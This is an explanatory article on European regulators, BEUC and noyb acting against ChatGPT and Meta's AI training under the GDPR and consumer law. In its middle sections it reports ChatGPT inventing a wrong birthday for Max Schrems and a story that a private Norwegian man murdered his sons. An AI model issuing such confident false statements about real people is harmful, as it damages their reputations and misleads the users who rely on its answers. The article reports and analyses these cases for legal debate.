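# The case of noyb and BEUC for regulators to act against AI chatbots

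## 2023: BEUC asks authorities to investigate ChatGPT under existing law

BEUC and noyb are European advocacy groups that have pressed regulators since 2023 to apply existing law to AI chatbots. BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is a Brussels-based federation of national consumer associations. noyb, short for "none of your business", is a non-profit in Vienna that brings complaints and lawsuits under EU privacy law. Between them, they have challenged ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, and the AI models that Meta trains on posts by Facebook and Instagram users.

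The groups did not always want the same thing. A group can ask an authority to open an investigation, order a company to correct or delete data about someone, halt the training of a model or block a whole service. An authority needs much firmer grounds to block a service than to investigate it. BEUC's campaign of spring 2023, the earliest of these efforts, asked for investigations.

### The two organisations and their tools

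BEUC, founded in 1962, represents its members before the EU institutions on subjects from food and energy to financial services. BEUC's *Who we are* gives its membership as 42 organisations from 31 countries; during the ChatGPT campaign it had 46 from 32. BEUC cannot give orders to companies, but it can write to the authorities that can, and EU consumer law provides a formal channel for some of its warnings. National consumer authorities work together in the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) network, and designated outside bodies may send the network an "external alert" about a trader they suspect of breaking the law. The European Commission's *2022-2023 biennial overview of actions carried out by national authorities* (2024) reports that 77 bodies have this right. They sent 50 of the 93 alerts that circulated in those two years. Many led to action, but the authorities have no duty to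 open a case in response to an alert.

noyb owes its existence to Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner. It concentrates on companies because, as noyb explains on its website, commercial violations are frequent, affect millions of people and had no other organisation working on them. Its usual method is to file a complaint with a regulator, or a lawsuit, on behalf of a person whose data a company has processed. In EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight*, an interview with the network of digital rights groups to which it belongs, noyb gave the reason: most individuals find it too complicated and expensive to enforce their rights alone. EU privacy law allows non-profits to act for people in this way, and IAPP's *Schrems moves from dismantling to assembling with new NGO*, a report from the privacy profession's trade association, pointed out that it also lets noyb pick the country whose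 regulator or courts look most favourable.

Since late 2024 noyb has also been able to bring representative actions, in which one organisation sues on behalf of a group of consumers. According to McCann FitzGerald's *What to expect*, Ireland designated noyb to bring such actions on 11 October 2024, for infringements from 25 June 2023 onwards. Arnold & Porter's *Privacy Rights Group NOYB Now Qualified To Bring Collective Redress Actions* (2024) dates noyb's approval to sue in European courts to 2 December 2024. Arnold & Porter likens these cases to American class actions, except that in the EU only approved non-profits may bring them.

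### The privacy rules in outline

Most of the disputes concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and extends to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person. This includes public information and false statements about a named person. The company that decides why and how to process the data is called the controller and is responsible for compliance.

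A controller needs a legal basis for whatever it does with personal data. Article 6 lists six, of which three matter here: the person's consent, the performance of a contract with that person, and the company's legitimate interest, which counts only if the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it. The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires the controller to keep the data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the data about them and to information on where the company got it. Article 16 entitles them to have errors corrected, which the law calls rectification.

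Anyone who thinks a company has broken these rules in handling their data can complain to a data protection authority under Article 77. The authority must look into the complaint and report back, and if it does neither, Article 78 lets the complainant take it to court. A letter or an external alert does not place these duties on the authority.

If a company has its main EU establishment in one member state, that state's authority leads in cross-border cases, under a system known as the one-stop-shop. Many American technology firms run their European business from Dublin, so the lead often falls to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. As an exception, the urgency procedure in Article 66 lets another national authority impose temporary measures on its own territory for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority.

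### Italy's order of 30 March 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first regulator to enforce these rules against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023, news came out of a breach affecting users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante issued an order against OpenAI. Its announcement, which the German legal publisher Otto Schmidt reprinted in English as *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, gave four grounds. OpenAI did not inform people that it was collecting their data. It appeared to have no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. Tests had shown that ChatGPT's statements did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data. OpenAI also had no way to check users' ages, although it meant the service for people over 13. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a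 later decision in the same case, again mentions the inaccurate data and the missing age check.

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so there was no lead authority and the Garante did not need the GDPR's urgency procedure. The Garante's president instead signed the order alone, as an urgent measure under the authority's internal rules. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records its ratification on 8 April.

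The Garante temporarily limited the processing of personal data in Italy under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR and gave OpenAI 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply. A chatbot can hardly answer a user without processing that user's data, and OpenAI itself responded by blocking access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body. Accounts often call the order a ban, which it strictly was not, though the result for Italian users was the same.

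The block lasted about four weeks. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, promised to suspend the limitation if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used data and show it to people before they signed up. It had to stop relying on contract as its legal basis for training on users' data and choose between consent and legitimate interest. It had to let everyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. It also had to give non-users an easy way to object to the use of their data. The remaining conditions were an immediate age check, a plan for stricter age verification by 30 September, and an information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI reopened the service in Italy on 28 April, while the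 Garante's inquiry continued.

### BEUC's campaign, March to June 2023

BEUC first publicly called for an investigation on the day of the Italian order, in response to an American complaint. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, had that day filed a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-4 model with the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law. In the press release *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023), BEUC's deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, took up the complaint's concerns about consumer protection, privacy and public safety and called on EU and national authorities in those fields to investigate at once. The Italian order did not prompt BEUC's call, as the Garante announced the order only on 31 March and the press release does not mention Italy.

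The two groups coordinated the timing of their requests but asked for different things. *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023) reports that CAIDP wanted the FTC to "halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI" until safeguards were in place, and to make the company submit its products to independent assessment before and after launch. That same week, more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful models. BEUC asked for investigations rather than a moratorium, and a spokesperson told Meyer that the organisation hoped product safety, data protection and consumer authorities would all take part.

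In April BEUC put the request in writing to two networks of national authorities, the CPC network for consumer protection and the Consumer Safety Network for product safety. It published the letter to the CPC network on 24 April as *Call for action to open an inquiry on generative AI systems* (2023). As the Reuters journalist Foo reported in *Consumer protection bodies urged to investigate ChatGPT, others*, BEUC warned in the letters that chatbots produce text that looks true and reliable but is often wrong. It said such text can mislead consumers and end up in deceptive advertising, and that children and young people are more exposed to these risks than adults. BEUC asked the consumer authorities to find out where such systems were already on the market and what "remedial action" would prevent harm. It asked the safety authorities to exchange information and open their own investigation.

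BEUC's phrase "remedial action" was broad enough to include taking a product off the market if an authority found a serious danger. But BEUC left the choice of remedy to the authorities, to be made after they had investigated, whereas CAIDP wanted deployment to stop first.

The third step came on 20 June 2023, when national consumer groups approached their own authorities. They timed this with a report by the Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet), a publicly funded member of BEUC. The report, *Ghost in the machine* (2023), explains how generative AI works, how it harms consumers and which laws might apply, including data protection, consumer, product safety, competition and liability law. BEUC and people from the German consumer federation, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the digital rights group Access Now contributed to it.

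BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023) describes a much wider range of harms than the April letters. A chatbot may give wrong medical advice, or imitate human feeling so well that a user feels guilty about not paying for something. Image generators sexualise women, especially women of colour, far more often than men. Developers may take photographs from social media without a lawful basis or the knowledge of the people in them, and fraudsters can produce convincing messages in bulk. BEUC presents several of these examples as things that systems "could" or "may" do. The examples are not enough to show that a particular company had broken a particular law, but they are reasonable grounds for an authority to investigate.

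Consumer organisations in 13 countries alerted their authorities, although BEUC's announcement gives the number of countries as 14. A footnote to the announcement lists 14 organisations from 13 countries, including two from Greece. The fourteenth country is presumably France, where UFC-Que Choisir supported the action by publishing an article to warn consumers. Agence Europe's *Consumer associations in 13 EU countries call on their authorities* gives the correct number but wrongly places all 13 countries in the EU. Ten are EU members, and the other three are Iceland, North Macedonia and Norway.

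### Why not wait for the AI Act?

Millions of people were using ChatGPT within months of its release, so BEUC reasoned that any harm it did was already happening. The EU was working on a law for AI, the AI Act, but it would take years to pass and take effect, and companies still had to follow existing law in the meantime. Pachl argued in June that data protection, safety and consumer law apply to every product and service, whether or not it contains AI. BEUC therefore concluded that authorities had both the power and the responsibility to investigate without waiting for the AI Act. In the Norwegian Consumer Council's *New report* (2023), Finn Myrstad, who directs digital policy at the council, called on national authorities to fill the gap with robust enforcement until the new rules arrived.

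The forecast about timing proved correct. The EU institutions agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 and it entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, did not begin to apply until August 2025. In *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023), BEUC welcomed the right to complain to an authority about an AI system and to seek collective redress, but called the law as a whole underwhelming.

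The claim that existing law already applied is sound in general, but much stronger for some laws than for others. Data protection law supported it best, as the Garante had shown by using it. Consumer law supports it less well. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices forbids traders to mislead people into a purchase or similar decision that they would not otherwise have made. That clearly covers a chatbot that plays on a user's loneliness to sell a subscription, but probably not a wrong answer to a medical question, unless the company had overstated its product's reliability. Product safety law was the least certain. The directive in force in 2023 dated from 2001 and was written with physical goods in mind, and lawyers disputed whether software on its own counted as a product.

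Given these doubts, the best reply to BEUC is that regulators needed time to work out how old law applies to a new technology. An authority that rushes may choose the wrong legal category, lose in court and leave the public worse protected than before. The Garante's April conditions give this argument some support. The authority told OpenAI to correct false data about people, but acknowledged in the same sentence that correction might be technically impossible. Correction is difficult because a language model, as the Norwegian Consumer Council explains, predicts the next word from patterns in its training data, and its answers vary from one user to the next, so there is no single entry for an engineer to correct. The Garante also ruled out contract as a legal basis but let OpenAI choose between the two alternatives, reserving the right to examine the choice later.

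This objection is serious against a ban or a fine but much weaker against an investigation, because an investigation is how a regulator works such things out. OpenAI held the facts that would settle the legal questions (which data it had used, what it told its users, how it checked their ages), and authorities have the power to demand them. BEUC's case is also stronger because it never presented existing law as sufficient. It wanted a strict AI Act as well, and enforcement of existing law in the meantime.

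A stronger version of the reply is that authorities may have lacked the staff and expertise to act. The Norwegian Consumer Council partly conceded this when it called for more resources for enforcement bodies. Niko Härting, a Berlin technology lawyer, pointed to a political obstacle, telling Meyer that there was "no chance" of EU-level regulators acting while the AI Act was still under negotiation. His prediction was fairly accurate, but it doesn't show that regulators were right not to act.

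### What the authorities did

Data protection authorities acted first. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities coordinate, set up a task force on ChatGPT in April, following the Italian order. BEUC can claim little credit for the task force, since it predated the June alerts.

The consumer authorities, to which BEUC had addressed its most detailed request, did much less. As a network, they acknowledged the request but did not investigate. The European Commission's overview of their work, published in July 2024, fifteen months after BEUC's letter, mentioned the letter, the June alerts and the Norwegian report under "key market trends". It recorded the authorities' view that generative AI "requires further assessment". The coordinated actions it described concerned marketplaces, social media, travel agencies, payment services and ticket resellers, but not chatbots.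 The network had investigators but chose to use them on other matters. In November 2023, for example, authorities from 24 countries examined the accounts of 576 social media influencers for hidden advertising. Individual countries may have made inquiries about chatbots that the overview does not cover.

The request got a little attention in the European Parliament, where Da Re (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and consumer protection*, cited the June alerts and asked the Commission how it would set up research into protecting consumers from AI. In the United States, where CAIDP had asked for much more, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into OpenAI, as BEUC noted that October in *EU risks under-regulating generative AI*.

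BEUC's request was modest and legally easy to grant. The weakness in its approach was less its reasoning than its use of letters, which the recipients were free to ignore. noyb filed its 2024 and 2025 complaints about ChatGPT under Article 77 of the GDPR, which does not let authorities ignore complaints.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* had earlier reported some doubt over whether a chatbot fitted the legal categories. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, users' well-being and fundamental rights, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.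 Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. The search function's 159.1 million users are only part of the chatbot's audience.

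## 2024 and 2025: noyb's two complaints over false statements about people

The Garante had listed ChatGPT's false statements about people among its four grounds in 2023, and BEUC had counted misleading answers among many other harms. noyb made false statements about people the basis of two complaints. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024, over a wrong date of birth, and the second in Norway in March 2025, over a double murder that ChatGPT had invented. noyb did not ask an authority to block ChatGPT in either complaint.

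noyb was not the first to try this. The Polish security researcher Lukasz Olejnik had complained to his national authority in August 2023, after failing to get OpenAI to correct errors about him.

### The wrong birthday

noyb brought the Austrian complaint on 29 April 2024 for an unnamed "public figure", and Max Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the person in question. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date for his birthday when it could have replied that it had no such information. Schrems asked OpenAI for a copy of the data it held about him, and asked it to correct or erase the date.

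OpenAI refused to do either with the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), the company said it could not correct the data. It could block certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but then ChatGPT would give no information about him. *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (Theodore Christakis, 2024) quotes a further reason from the complaint, which is that OpenAI thought a total block would violate its freedom to inform and the public's right to know about a public figure. noyb says OpenAI responded to the request for a copy by disclosing nothing about the data it processed, where the data came from or who received them.

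noyb therefore alleged two kinds of violation. The wrong date breached the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), and the empty reply breached the right of access in Article 15, together with Article 12(3), which sets the deadline for answering such requests. It asked the Austrian authority, the DSB, to investigate how OpenAI ensures the accuracy of personal data in its language models. It also wanted an order to answer the access request, an order to bring the processing into line with the GDPR, and a fine.

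A wrong birthday does little damage, but it makes a good test case because nobody can dispute that the date is false. To show that the problem was general, noyb cited a New York Times report that chatbots invent information between 3 and 27 per cent of the time. That figure dates from 2023 and describes models that their makers have since replaced. It came from a test in which chatbots summarised texts they were given, so it did not measure how often ChatGPT was wrong about people. noyb's legal argument doesn't depend on the rate, since each person has a right to accurate data however rare the errors are.

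### The invented murders

The Norwegian case is far more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who holds no public role and has no criminal record, asked ChatGPT in August 2024 who he was. The complaint that noyb (2025) filed with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, reproduces the answer. ChatGPT said that Holmen had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and that their bodies had been found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that he had tried to kill a third son and had been sentenced to 21 years.

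Some of the details were true. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. noyb treats the mix of true and false details as an aggravating factor, but the true ones are weak evidence that the model had stored facts about Holmen's family, because Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and having three children is not unusual. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that, according to noyb, Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother, and that these could have influenced the answer. noyb said it could not find out more because OpenAI does not reply to access requests.

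Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, consider libel law a possible but not ideal route, because the rules differ between countries and aim more at damages than at preventing a repetition. They think the rights to correction and erasure may protect people better, if companies can find a technical way to comply. Libel also generally requires that someone else has read the statement, which the accuracy principle does not. In its complaint, noyb mentions only a fear that the story might leak.

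OpenAI sent Holmen a template reply when he complained. It later told the BBC that the case concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which it had since improved by adding web search. noyb accepts that the newer version no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but the original conversation still existed when noyb filed its complaint. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) adds that ChatGPT by default feeds users' conversations back into training, so the false story may have become part of the training data, though noyb has no evidence that it did.

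noyb asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to "fine-tune" the model (train it further) so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also wanted a temporary limit on the processing of only his data during the investigation, under Article 58(2)(f), the power the Garante had used for the whole of Italy. noyb also suggested a fine.

### Does a warning cure the error?

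ChatGPT shows its users a notice that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. noyb's lawyers reply that a company cannot spread a falsehood and then add that everything it said may be untrue. The accuracy principle places the duty on the controller, but a notice leaves the checking to the reader. In a case like Holmen's, the reader may have no easy way to check, because a neighbour or employer who finds no press report of the murders may conclude that the search was not thorough enough.

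Christakis views these notices more positively. He calls them "explainers" because users learn from them how the system works. He also thinks companies could do more to avoid confident but wrong answers about people.

The data protection authorities came close to noyb's position in May 2024, when the EDPB published a report by its ChatGPT taskforce. A Reuters article on ThePrint quotes the taskforce as finding that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as factually accurate. The taskforce also found that telling users about the system's limits helps to avoid misunderstanding but is "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

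This is good support for noyb on disclaimers, but it is not a ruling against OpenAI. The taskforce described its findings as a common denominator among authorities that were still investigating. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a law firm's summary of the report, calls the views preliminary. It notes that the taskforce also accepted, in OpenAI's favour, that the purpose of the processing is to train ChatGPT, not necessarily to provide accurate information. The authorities did not settle what OpenAI must do when it cannot correct an error. According to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, they observed that OpenAI steers people towards erasure in such cases, and said that people must be able to exercise their rights easily.

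### Where would OpenAI correct a birthday?

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that the GDPR's rules on accuracy assume an error that someone can locate and correct. In a customer database, for example, a clerk can open the record and correct a wrong date. When ChatGPT gives a wrong date, the error could come from the training data, the model's parameters or the process that produces the answer, and the remedy is different in each case.

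Suppose a web page in the training data gave the wrong birthday for Schrems. OpenAI could correct or delete its copy of the page if it could find it, but the company says it has no index that links its training data to particular people. Even if OpenAI found the page, the correction would affect only models trained afterward. There may also be no such page, because a model that has not learned someone's birthday can still produce a plausible date.

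The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to calculate the next word. No single parameter contains the birthday. OpenAI could fine-tune the model on the correct date, which would make the right answer more likely, but it could not test every way of asking the question. Deleting the date would mean making the model unable to reproduce it, and Binns and Edwards say researchers are still studying whether such measures are feasible. OpenAI could also retrain the whole model without the data. noyb says nothing less would let Holmen be sure the murder story was gone. Christakis objects that continual retraining would be expensive, harmful to the environment and, because the errors arise by chance, sometimes ineffective.

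OpenAI can intervene most easily in ChatGPT's output. It can delete a stored conversation. For future answers, it can suppress replies about people on a list of removal requests, or have ChatGPT look up the date of birth on the web. OpenAI said in 2024 that its filters could only block all information about Schrems, although Christakis expects that they may one day be able to remove a single false claim.

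noyb does not accept a filter as compliance. Its main reason is that the false information stays inside the system, and the GDPR applies to data that a company holds internally as much as to data it shares. Schrems had also asked for a correction, and silence about him is not a correction. Binns and Edwards supply a practical reason as well, since they think filters based on names will probably fail. Someone who asks when the founder of noyb was born has not typed his name.

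noyb's main reason is convincing if the model has memorised a false date from its training data. It is much less convincing if the model makes up a date each time someone asks. In that case there is no stored falsehood to delete, only a tendency to guess, and a filter or a refusal to answer deals with that fairly well. Holmen's story looks like an invention of this kind, since no newspaper can have reported his conviction. noyb itself explains that chatbots "just make up stories", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the false story remains in the system afterwards. Its better argument against filters is that they are unreliable and remove true information along with the false.

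### Can probable text be inaccurate data?

OpenAI's general defence is that ChatGPT predicts likely words and does not look up facts. On this view, ChatGPT's answers are not records about anyone, and it makes little sense to call them inaccurate. OpenAI also tells users in its privacy policy not to rely on the accuracy of the output, and warns that it may be unable to correct every error.

This explains how the error arises, but the law still applies to the answer. A sentence stating that Arve Hjalmar Holmen of Trondheim killed his sons is personal data about him, however it was produced. How accurate a system must be does depend on its purpose. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office proposed in April 2024 that a tool for inventing game plots need not be accurate about the real people it mentions, while a tool for summarising customer complaints must be. ChatGPT can serve both purposes,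 but a person who asks it who someone is or when they were born wants a factual answer.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority raised a more fundamental objection to noyb's demands, arguing that a language model contains no personal data. Training breaks text into fragments called tokens and converts them into numbers that capture general patterns, so in the authority's view the link to particular people is lost. It also argued that the model's output is newly created rather than retrieved. Researchers can sometimes extract personal data from a model, but the authority did not count this because it considered extraction too difficult for ordinary users. It concluded that people cannot demand to access, correct or delete data in the model itself.

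Critics answered that any personal data that come out of a model must have been in it. Christakis reports that they find this especially clear for facts found all over the internet, such as Donald Trump's date of birth. He considers the question unsettled, and several data scientists told him that the answer depends on how developers build the model. In December 2024, the EDPB also said that authorities must assess case by case whether a model is anonymous.

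Even if Hamburg is right, noyb's complaints would still largely hold. The Hamburg authority says that people can still demand correction and deletion in a chatbot's input and output, and both complaints began with outputs. But noyb would lose its argument that a filter leaves false personal data in the model. An authority could still require fine-tuning to improve the answers, but it would have less reason to prefer fine-tuning to a filter that worked.

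### Would strict accuracy rule out chatbots?

Christakis worries most that regulators will demand too much. If they insisted on absolute accuracy, or imposed fines for harmless errors such as a celebrity's wrong birthday, they could make AI systems costly to offer in Europe and less useful. The birthday example is very close to Schrems's case.

*Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* (2025) explains that the GDPR's accuracy principle does not require complete accuracy in all circumstances. Article 5(1)(d) requires "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data, so the disagreement is over which steps are reasonable. Christakis describes a classifier that detects when a question concerns a private person and makes the chatbot decline to answer, which would have prevented the false statements about Holmen. For a public figure, ChatGPT can search the web or reply that it does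 not know. People could still use a chatbot to translate a letter or write a story with these measures in place.

noyb's public statements are stricter than its legal case needs them to be. Its lawyer Maartje de Graaf said in 2024 that a system which cannot produce accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". Taken literally, this would keep chatbots from discussing any living person until they stopped making mistakes, and Christakis's objection to it is sound. The request that OpenAI fine-tune its model to "eliminate" inaccurate results about Holmen has a similar weakness, because no engineer could confirm that the company had complied. An order to take specified steps, and to show how well they work, would be easier to defend and to enforce.

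### Both cases go to Dublin

noyb directed both complaints against OpenAI OpCo, LLC, in San Francisco and not against OpenAI's Irish company. It wanted to keep the cases away from the Irish DPC, which would take the lead under the one-stop-shop if OpenAI's main EU establishment was in Dublin. In the Norwegian complaint it called the Dublin office "probably just a pro forma office", opened after the Italian order so that OpenAI could benefit from the Irish authority's "protection by inaction". A search on LinkedIn had turned up 22 employees there, most of them in sales and customer support. noyb inferred that the decisions about the language model were made in the United States.

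A LinkedIn search is weak evidence, but the argument had a precedent. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google even though the company had its European headquarters in Dublin, because that office did not then decide how Google processed the data. In Poland, Olejnik had relied on the same decision. noyb also argued that, if the American and Irish companies were jointly responsible, Article 26(3) let Holmen choose which of them to pursue. The article does allow this, but it does not say which authority should then handle the complaint.

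The argument failed in practice. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, its log of the Austrian case, shows that the DSB tried to arrange a settlement in May 2024 and said it would otherwise send the complaint to Ireland. In June OpenAI answered the access request, though noyb considered the reply incomplete. In July the DSB gave noyb two weeks to contest a settlement, and noyb responded on 5 August. On 6 September the DSB found that it did not have sole jurisdiction. The Irish DPC passed the case to a complaint-handling unit on 20 January 2025, the last step in the log.

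The Norwegian complaint took the same route more quickly. The Irish DPC was the lead authority by 30 June 2025, according to noyb's case log, which has no later entry. Both cases were still open in autumn 2026. noyb's overview of AI cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, listed the Austrian one as pending in late October, two years and five months after noyb filed it, and the Norwegian case was still logged as pending in late November. noyb's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 460 pending cases in all and criticises a lack of enforcement by data protection authorities.

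The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has closed at least one other complaint about access to data at OpenAI. In June 2023, a person asked OpenAI for, among other things, a copy of all their personal data used in training, and that October they complained to the Dutch authority. According to the DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), the case reached Dublin in April 2024, and the DPC wrote to OpenAI in September. OpenAI then supplied a copy of the data it held and some information about its training. The person replied that they were still dissatisfied and also objected to the use of their data for training.

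OpenAI answered that it could search its training data for a specific identifier such as an email address, but that this would not find every passage about a person. It had searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The DPC considered the dispute apparently resolved and asked the complainant to say if they disagreed. When the complainant did not reply, the DPC treated the complaint as withdrawn. It signed the record on 9 May 2025, nineteen months after the complaint. The DPC did not rule on whether a search for an email address satisfies the right of access.

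## 2024 to 2026: noyb's attempt to stop Meta training AI on users' posts

noyb complained about OpenAI after ChatGPT had made false statements about people. With Meta it tried to act before any harm was done. In June 2024 it asked authorities to halt the company's AI training before it began, because it doubted that anyone could take the data out afterwards.

### The complaints of 6 June 2024

In spring 2024 Meta told its European users that it would change its privacy policy on 26 June so that it could train AI on what they had put on Facebook and Instagram. It relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis, and users who disagreed could fill in an objection form. noyb (2024) read the policy as covering nearly everything Meta had collected since 2007, including private images, tracking data and the contents of dormant accounts, with chats between individuals the only clear exception. Meta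 described the purpose only as "AI technology", which Schrems said could mean a chatbot, aggressive advertising or even a killer drone.

noyb filed complaints for local users in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain. The Norwegian Consumer Council, the BEUC member behind the 2023 report on generative AI, joined the complaint in Norway. In Norwegian Consumer Council's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024), it accused Meta of making the objection process deliberately cumbersome.

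noyb mainly alleged that Meta had no legal basis under Article 6(1) of the GDPR. It also invoked Article 9(1), which restricts the use of sensitive data such as political opinions and ethnicity, and Articles 12 and 13, on informing people. It alleged breaches of the rights to object and to have data erased or its use restricted, under Articles 17, 18, 19 and 21. The remaining allegations concerned the general principles in Article 5 and the duty in Article 25 to build data protection into a system's design.

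An ordinary complaint would have gone to the Irish DPC and taken far longer than the 20 days left, so noyb asked the authorities to halt the training under the urgency procedure. It pointed out that the EDPB had already issued two urgent decisions concerning Meta, though only the second is a good precedent. The board found no urgency in 2021, but in 2023 it told the DPC to ban Meta from relying on contract or legitimate interest for behavioural advertising.

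On 10 June Meta said it would train only on public content and would leave out content from minors. This was much narrower than noyb's reading of the policy, although that reading was reasonable given the policy's wording. Meta's plans were also unclear later. Paulina Jo Pesch, a German law professor, reports in *AI hot mess* (2025) that in September 2025 Meta's objection page still allowed training on people's conversations with its AI, and on private messages if someone in the chat shared them with the AI.

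### A pause without an order

Meta postponed the training on 14 June 2024 at the Irish DPC's request. noyb got the halt it wanted eight days after filing, without any authority using the urgency procedure. The complaints probably added to the pressure, but they were not the only source. Norway's authority had called the plan's legality doubtful two days before noyb filed, and a German consumer organisation had also sent Meta a warning letter.

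According to *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, noyb's log of the Austrian case, the Austrian authority refused on 9 August to start an urgency procedure because Meta had already stopped. It added that a complainant has no individual right to such a procedure, and on 30 August it forwarded the complaint to Ireland. The second reason matters more for noyb's strategy because, on this view, a person can require an authority to deal with a complaint but not to act fast, even where delay might make the complaint pointless.

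The Irish DPC was more forceful with X (formerly Twitter). X had been training its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts since May 2024 and, unlike Meta, had not waited for the regulator. The DPC applied to the Irish High Court in early August, and on 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had collected up to 1 August. Four days later, noyb filed complaints in nine countries, arguing that the DPC was concentrating on safeguards and avoiding the question of whether X could use the posts without consent. On 4 September X made its commitment permanent and the DPC ended the court case, so the court never ruled on that question. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

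X's case shows that the Irish authority could stop a company within days when it chose to go to court. The suspension came before noyb's complaints, so noyb can take little credit for it.

### The EDPB's opinion and Meta's second plan

On the day the X case ended, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models in general. The EDPB adopted *Opinion 28/2024* on 17 December 2024. It covers when a model counts as anonymous, how a company can use legitimate interest to justify developing or deploying one, and what follows if the training was unlawful.

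The opinion went against Schrems's claim that the law required Meta to ask for consent. The board accepted that legitimate interest can be a basis for training if the company passes the usual three-part test. The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real, and developing a conversational assistant can qualify, as Fox Rothschild's *How legitimate is your interest when it comes to developing AI models* (2024) explains. The company must also show that it could not pursue that interest with less personal data, or with none. Finally, people's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest. The board did not apply the test to Meta. National authorities have to take "utmost account" of the opinion, according to slides by the board's secretariat (EDPB (2025)), but they decide each case on its facts.

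Meta revised its plan and took it back to the DPC, which consulted the other authorities and recommended further safeguards. Meta improved the objection form and added measures to strip identifying details from the data. On 14 April 2025 it announced that training would start on 27 May. Meta would use adults' public posts, comments and photos, going back to the day they opened their accounts, along with their interactions with its AI. The DPC neither formally approved the plan nor prohibited it, and told Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards were working.

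On 14 May noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter. noyb, which can now bring representative actions, said it could seek an injunction forcing Meta to delete any illegally trained model. It also said damages could reach around €200 billion, or €500 for each of 400 million users. That figure assumes every user would win and is not a forecast of what a court would award. Meta rejected the letter and called its plan "fully compliant" with EU rules, as Brussels Signal reported in *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025).

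The first group to reach court was Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. On 12 May it asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction covering the public posts but not the AI interactions. The court refused on 23 May, and Meta began training four days later. Because the proceedings were urgent, the court made only a summary review, and Meta only had to show that its factual claims were more likely true than not.

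### Is AI training a legitimate interest?

noyb's objection to the purpose was good in 2024, since nobody can weigh an interest in an undefined "AI technology". By 2025 Meta had a better answer. It told the Cologne court that it wanted to build an assistant that could reply in chats, help plan a holiday, draft texts and create images, and that understood regional customs. The court considered this specific enough. noyb complained that Meta was putting its wish to make money above users' rights, but EU case law accepts commercial interests as legitimate, so this complaint belongs in the balancing test.

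Part of noyb's original objection still stands, however. Pesch points out that the court never mentioned Llama, the general-purpose model Meta was training, which other developers can download and adapt. Building a holiday-planning assistant is a well-defined purpose, but Meta cannot know everything that others will do with Llama.

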